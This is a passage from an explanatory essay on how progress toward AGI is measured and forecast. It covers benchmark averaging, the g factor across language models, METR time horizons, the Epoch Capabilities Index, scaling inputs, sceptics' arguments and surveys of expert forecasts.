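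Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A developer can paste a whole project into a model's prompt so the model doesn't need to remember it, or add a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. The notes that Astra wrote for itself while playing ARC-AGI-3 served the same purpose. Brockman treats such differences as a detail, but Hendrycks and colleagues think they matter, because long prompts are expensive and won't work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. The claim about long jobs is a prediction, and it would be refuted if agents did such jobs well from notes alone.

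In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still featured only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores are a poor guide to that year's models. However, anyone can mark the tests by hand.

### How the choice of average changes the answer

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on weighting the ten domains equally, which the authors describe as one of many reasonable choices. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, the total would be 74%.

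It depends even more on adding the scores rather than multiplying them. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would have an arithmetic mean of (9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90%, which looks very close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with this profile would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

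Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this into a general method. For scores s₁ to sₙ, he uses the family of averages

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength fully make up for a weakness. As p falls, weak scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p approaches minus infinity. If the imaginary system improves from 0% to 1% in memory, its arithmetic mean is 90.1%, its geometric mean is 63% and its harmonic mean is 9%.

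Fourati applied this to an earlier version of GPT-5's profile, which had a total score of 58%. The geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean was about zero. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. However, the 16% isn't robust, because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory should make the geometric mean zero too, but he replaces zeros with a tiny positive score, in effect a millionth of full marks. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%.

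He also points out that the best version of GPT-5 solved about 18% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't in the same units as an average over ten abilities.

His main argument is better. Human abilities depend on each other, and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. But how much one weakness matters depends on the job. A family doctor needs to remember her patients, but a translator of unrelated leaflets doesn't need to remember last week's. Henry Molaison lost nearly all his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he could hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. A strict geometric mean might put him near zero, which seems absurd as a measure of his intelligence but less absurd as a measure of whether he could have held down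 most jobs.

No average is correct for every purpose. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids averaging across abilities. It scores each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, by the system's worst result in that family. To reach a given level, a system has to pass a threshold in every family. This is the strictest form of the view that intelligence has several dimensions, but somebody still has to choose the families and the thresholds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's grid, proposes a new list of human abilities, arguing that existing tests neither cover all of human cognition nor reliably compare machines with people.

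### The monkey and the moon

All these schemes assume that better scores are some sort of progress. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists this assumption, that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, as one of four common fallacies about AI. Her examples are the claim that Deep Blue was the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's description of its quiz-playing program Watson as a first step into a new era, and the claim that OpenAI's GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence.

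The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He complained that AI researchers believed they had been inching along a continuum since their first programs, and so counted any improvement, however trivial, as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense was the recurring obstacle for AI researchers.

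The comparison is compatible with a single scale, though it is usually taken as an argument against one. Height is a single scale, and a monkey at the top of a 100-metre tree is about a four-millionth of the way to the moon, but it can't get any further by climbing. The analogy shows that a method can produce real gains for a while and then stop working, and that early gains don't indicate how far the method will go.

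Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis is similar: building and studying broad intelligence differs in kind from doing so for narrow intelligence. This is a claim about research as much as about the machines. It could be true even if the machines' abilities formed a smooth scale, just as tree-climbing and rocketry are different subjects although both are ways of gaining height.

One way to test such claims is to see whether progress on one task brought progress on others. Deep Blue's progress in chess didn't, so the monkey is a fair comparison. AlphaZero's method carried over to other board games but needed more engineering to go beyond them.

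GPT-3 is now Mitchell's weakest example. OpenAI kept its basic approach of pre-training a network on text, and later models improved at many things at once. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 higher than GPT-4 in seven of their ten domains, and gave both models full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Such questions are easy to answer from text, so the marks don't show that machines have all the common sense Dreyfus had in mind. But they do count against the idea that the problem of common sense would stop this line of research early.

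The improvement wasn't all transfer, though. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained were for vision and hearing, which OpenAI had to add. GPT-4 had scored zero on both because, according to the paper, it couldn't process images or sound. Memory storage didn't improve, so Goertzel could reasonably argue that current LLMs will remain closed-scope AI until they can learn from experience after training.

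### Whether scores rise and fall together

Psychologists have a method for testing whether different abilities have something in common. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He suggested that a single factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers now usually estimate g by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This combination, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

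Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing, because companies stop using old benchmarks and the new ones didn't exist when older models were released. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to meet his criteria for a reliable comparison. All 28 pairs of these benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

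For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component explained 90% of the variation. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. For five benchmarks, that is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 90% if r is 0.875. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found a figure of 66% for 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

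These figures seem to support one scale strongly, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, but part of the pattern arises simply because models have improved over time. Early models were bad at everything and later ones are better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across the years even if the abilities they measure have no connection. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, because older children are taller and know more words. Krakauer acknowledges this problem, and adds that models share much of their training data and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind.

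He partly dealt with the problem by looking at shorter periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variation explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The decline in Krakauer's title is the fall after early 2024, which coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated deep search, as in hard mathematics, from broad recall. If so, a company could now improve one without improving the other as much, and a single scale would describe models less well than it used to.

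The evidence for this is thin. The last period has only four models, and with four models the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores are. Krakauer says the second factor can't be confirmed statistically. Two benchmarks outside his main group also hint at separate abilities. Their scores, for writing code and for difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04, though this too may rest on very few models.

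A strong common factor wouldn't mean that models are general. As Krakauer points out, psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, not for how many abilities somebody has. The method also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If every model scored zero on a test of storing memories, the scores wouldn't vary, so adding the test wouldn't weaken the first component. All five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis consist of written problems, so his results concern how models differ at solving those.

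Correlations also don't show that training on one task improves another, because companies train their models on many tasks at once. To test this, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model identically, except for giving one extra practice at a task such as chess problems, and then compare them on another, such as contract law. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores in their own study reflected achievement, much like the knowledge a person gains through schooling, and found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

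### Moravec's paradox and the single gap

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that making computers perform as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts was comparatively easy, but giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Marvin Minsky summarised this as "easy things are hard".

Moravec's explanation was that brains have been evolving to see and move for a very long time, while deliberate reasoning is a recent, thin layer on top. Because the older abilities work without conscious effort, people don't notice how much computation they involve and underestimate how hard they will be to reproduce. Mitchell finds this mistake in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

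The paradox has only partly held up. In 2021 Mitchell gave three examples of things people do without much thought that were among the hardest for machines: making sense of what they see, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Conversation is no longer among the hardest, since judges now often mistake a chatbot for a person. Vision has improved unevenly. GPT-5 got half marks for perceiving images and none for visual reasoning, such as working out how a shape looks when rotated. Walking through a crowd is still hard for robots.

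How easy a task is for people may therefore matter less than how much training data exists for it. The internet contains an enormous number of conversations but almost no record of how it feels to keep one's balance. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that models did best in areas with vast training data, such as knowledge, writing and mathematics. The paradox is convincing partly because people remember a program that can do calculus but can't fold a towel, and rarely mention the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

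Models still have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others well below it. Each ability therefore has its own gap between model and person, and some gaps are negative because the model is ahead. "How far are we from AGI?" has a single answer only after someone has chosen which abilities to count and how to combine them.

Forecasts of AGI based on the total score can differ greatly from those based on a single ability. GPT-5's total was 30 points above that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly two and a half years earlier. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% around the start of 2029, but a line through the two models' scores for memory storage stays at zero. Neither line is a sensible forecast, since each uses only two points. They differ because the total can keep rising while the slowest ability does not improve. Under any definition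 that requires all ten abilities, AGI arrives only when the slowest one reaches the required level.

Jaggedness also affects which dangers come first. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic virus or run a long cyberattack on a power grid. Both could be dangerous without other general abilities, such as a good long-term memory for details about a user. If a government's safety rules apply only once a system is AGI, they could take effect too late for both.

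## The argument that strong AI is becoming more likely

People who expect strong AI fairly soon, in the sense of AGI and not in Searle's sense, mostly argue from trends. The argument has four premises:

1. Measured ability is rising fast.
2. The rise covers many fields.
3. The inputs behind it (computing power, money and better algorithms) can keep growing for some years.
4. Test results carry over to real work.

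Some critics accept much of this and still reject the conclusion, because they think language models can't become general at any size.

### Measured ability is rising fast

The best-known evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, rather than giving them a percentage score. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

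METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

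Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon uses human time to measure how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. A task must also be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

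In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised series called Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

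METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20%. It measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May.

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It is 196.5 days when measured from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 in a year at the slowest of these rates and by a factor of 17 at the fastest.

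Close observers have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. He reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. Early the next year, a METR researcher's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 got halfway there about a month later, and the researcher wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

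METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

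The main objection is that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems, without METR's assumption about how difficulty grows with task length. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase between 2023 and early 2025, which probably inflates the recent growth rate.

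The easy stretch can't account for all of the growth, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and the horizon still rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between that model and Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which a model reaches a given level by only about five months. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

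### The rise covers many fields

METR's tasks are nearly all about computers, so they can't establish that AI is improving in general. Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on a wider range of benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all of these together from a large table of results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

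In Epoch's tables, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It gained 16.5 points in the first 21 months and nearly 25 in the next 21. Epoch puts the recent pace at 14 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the pace since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

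In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that public models alone could suggest a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make it clear that progress is accelerating.

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and soon solved the one remaining problem, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can't explain most of the rise. In November 2024, Terence Tao had said that the benchmark's hardest problems would probably resist AI for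 at least several years. His prediction failed in under two years, even though Epoch had added the harder Tier 4 in the meantime.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to examine fields as different as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another field.

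Critics object that the gains are concentrated in tasks whose answers a computer can check, because reinforcement learning works best on them. METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has often criticised inflated claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

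These results also expose a weakness in the ECI. Because it is built from existing benchmarks, it leaves out abilities that are hard to benchmark, such as judgment, which is difficult to score automatically. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's newest public model as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback the blogger collected was negative. The rise is therefore broad across tasks with checkable answers, but the evidence that it extends to other tasks is much weaker.

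### The inputs can keep growing for some years

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Together, these trends are equivalent to multiplying compute by 11 to 14 each year.

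Another Epoch report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), examined what could limit the growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit. Epoch expected a single site to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by then, and the largest AI data centre in its September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2, already used about 0.95 gigawatts. Chip supply was the next tightest limit, mainly because factories have limited capacity for packaging chips and making the fast memory they need. Training data was a looser limit.

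Money may run short sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of the current American economy. Growth has to slow before then unless AI earns enormous sums, so it could continue for some years but not indefinitely.

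Growth in one input, the compute used for reinforcement learning, may also have been a one-off. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies started from a low base when they scaled it up. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of a company's training compute to half, the company multiplied it by 50 without buying more chips, but that share can now at most double. The post therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no sign of this yet, but the predicted period has another year left.

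OpenAI's data partly support this account of where the gains came from. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's pre-trained models, which is essentially the average next-word loss described in the section on training. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering.

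On these figures, OpenAI's pre-training had stalled by 2024, but its models kept improving. Pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data.

In the most recent outside check, METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to another 12 months of progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times. Other people can't examine its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic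 in October 2026* (2026).

Compute could still become the bottleneck later. OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that Anthropic's recent speed-up from using AI in its research refutes the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since progress roughly doubled in speed without hitting one. He still finds it plausible that such bottlenecks will slow progress somewhat later.

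### Test results carry over to real work

This premise is the weakest. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, which makes it no use for them to an employer who can't tell the good attempts from the bad ones. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into METR's formula gives a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve reaches 99% reliability at tasks of roughly 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

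β-redex, a commenter on that post, doubted that any model would reach an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes, eight times GPT-5's, by the end of 2025. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a scoring program, whereas real work usually involves other people and unwritten goals. METR times people who have no more background than the AI, so a two-hour task would take a new freelancer two hours, but an employee who knows the project might need far less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

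Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether a model can fix real software bugs, had both faults when OpenAI audited it in February 2026. The Decoder reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores. But of the 138 problems OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the solutions that did pass the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality.

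Field data on programmers support the same conclusion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the result in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The gap could arise even if the code was good. If writing code is about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole job by 30%. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. AGI is supposed to do those things too, so speeding up only the coding isn't evidence of generality.

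Better evidence has come from inside the AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Researchers have to check the results closely because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

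The writer and investor Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue against extrapolating from time horizons at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing.

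Part of the gap comes from the units, because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers to a project, and an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four.

OpenAI's table allows a rough check on whether the gap is growing. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the table. Still, the results suggest that Naam is right about dependable work and that METR's trend is roughly right about what agents can sometimes do.

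Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the fourth premise by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead its capabilities index (ECI). A high ECI score therefore does not guarantee that a model can work to that standard.

### Whether language models are the wrong route

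Yann LeCun thinks that extrapolating these trends is a mistake because language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. He repeated this as recently as September 2026, according to Alliancy, a French technology magazine. One of his arguments, from lectures in 2023, is that errors accumulate. He supposed that each word a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, so an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying on course and a 10,000-word answer has almost none.

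The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Current models write long chains of reasoning in which they notice errors and backtrack, and agents rerun code that fails. METR's original paper attributes much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Longer reasoning has also made answers to hard mathematics problems much better, whereas the formula would predict that it makes them worse.

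LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of what children learn, such as how things fall and whether they fit in a box, because it is too obvious for people to write down. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model. He wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next in an abstract form rather than pixel by pixel, and then plan by predicting the results of their actions.

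In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He said a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. The prediction failed because text contains much more indirect information about the physical world than he had supposed. His broader point about physical skill has held up better, since robots still lag far behind language models.

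Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable because they do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on unusual ones. Unusual cases are endless, he argues, so more data changes which cases fail but does not eliminate the failures. He recommends combining networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, as a calculator or a proof checker does.

In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus published predictions about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He correctly expected it to keep making things up fluently, and its successors do too. He also expected that nobody could reliably connect its output to other programs, such as a database. That was reasonable for GPT-4 in its first months, but developers now routinely connect later models to search engines, databases and code.

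Those connections also support Marcus's position. An agent that runs code and checks proofs in Lean is a neural network working with symbolic tools, which is close to what he had recommended. The flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity figures also fits the view that bigger pre-training runs weren't enough. But the same connections make the sceptical case less useful for judging how near AGI is. The sceptics may well be right that scaling up a language model wouldn't produce AGI if the term means a network that only predicts text, but the leading companies stopped relying on such networks alone some time ago. The claim is much harder to defend if "language model" means whatever those companies now build, because those systems can gain new parts every few months.

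The missing part that worries people most is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new memories. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their failures. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play well.

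Continuing to train a model as it works adjusts its parameters to fit new experience, which tends to damage what they already encode. Because of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, developers mostly rely on notes and very long prompts instead. These were enough for Astra to learn the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they will be enough for long jobs, and an experienced employee often knows things that she couldn't put in a note.

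Time horizons are badly suited to detecting a lack of continual learning. METR deliberately chooses tasks that need no background, so a model that can't remember last month's work is at no disadvantage. The horizon could keep doubling for a while even if nobody made progress on continual learning. Very long tasks would eventually expose the problem, because nobody can finish a six-month project without learning along the way. OpenAI's research tasks and Epoch's office work should expose it sooner because they depend on knowing the project, but poor judgment could explain the disappointing results there equally well.

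### What the premises support together

When sceptics named a particular problem or test that models would fail, such as the moving table or FrontierMath, they were usually proved wrong, often within two years. They did better when they predicted that models would remain unreliable. The remaining doubts are mostly about reliability, judgment and learning on the job, so the sceptics' failed predictions are only weak evidence that they are wrong now.

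The premises together give fairly strong grounds to expect AI to complete much longer tasks by spring 2028, at least in self-contained computer work with checkable results. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach about a month of full-time work by then. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about half a year. The money and electricity for two more years of growth look available, so anyone who expects the trend to stop sooner needs to explain why.

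For AGI as a whole, the conclusion is weaker and depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues don't require a system to learn on the job, so by their standard more progress of the current kind only strengthens a claim they already make. Hendrycks and colleagues also require long-term memory, and the trends in this section don't show when systems will have it. Strong AI is more likely to arrive in the next decade than it seemed in 2022, because models have since overcome several obstacles that experts expected to last much longer. But we can't predict a date from these trends, because they mostly cover the abilities that are improving fastest.

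## What experts have forecast, and how the forecasts moved

Researchers predicted dates for human-level AI long before they had trends to extrapolate, and Mitchell collects several of these early forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the programmers behind the General Problem Solver, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon said that in 10 or 15 years a laboratory would produce something close to the robots of science fiction. A few years later Marvin Minsky thought people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

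All three forecasts were badly wrong. The closest thing to Shannon's robot was probably Shakey, a wheeled machine in California that could find its way around a few specially prepared rooms and push blocks. By Simon's deadline of 1980, the British and American governments had already cut their funding for AI after disappointing reviews, in the first of the slumps known as "AI winters". The generation Minsky had allowed was over by the 1990s, when Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised not to mention artificial intelligence in job applications. This is another example of the first-step fallacy, because the optimists took early success to mean that much of the work was done.

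Shane Legg's forecast has done much better. In 2008 he predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Chen and colleagues would say it has. But Legg's own definition of AGI fits the Competent level of DeepMind's grid, and he and his co-authors found no general system at that level in 2023. Depending on the definition, he may turn out to be right or a few years early. His is one of many forecasts about AI, and we remember it partly because it came close, so it doesn't show that people who give early dates are usually reliable.

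### Surveys of researchers

A survey avoids choosing a forecaster in hindsight, but its organizers still have to choose whom to ask. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year there would be an even chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040.

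Of their 170 respondents, 115 had attended a conference on either AGI or the philosophy and theory of AI. The AGI group's median was also 2040, but the median was 2050 among the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. People who go to AGI conferences are presumably more likely than most to believe that AGI is achievable.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this sample was unrepresentative. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are mostly senior researchers, and 80 of the 193 replied. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts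 did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were worried. Etzioni had asked the fellows only about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years can be worried about it today. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Etzioni's figures can also be grouped to show that three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, including those who answered "more than 25 years", which could mean 2042 or 2500.

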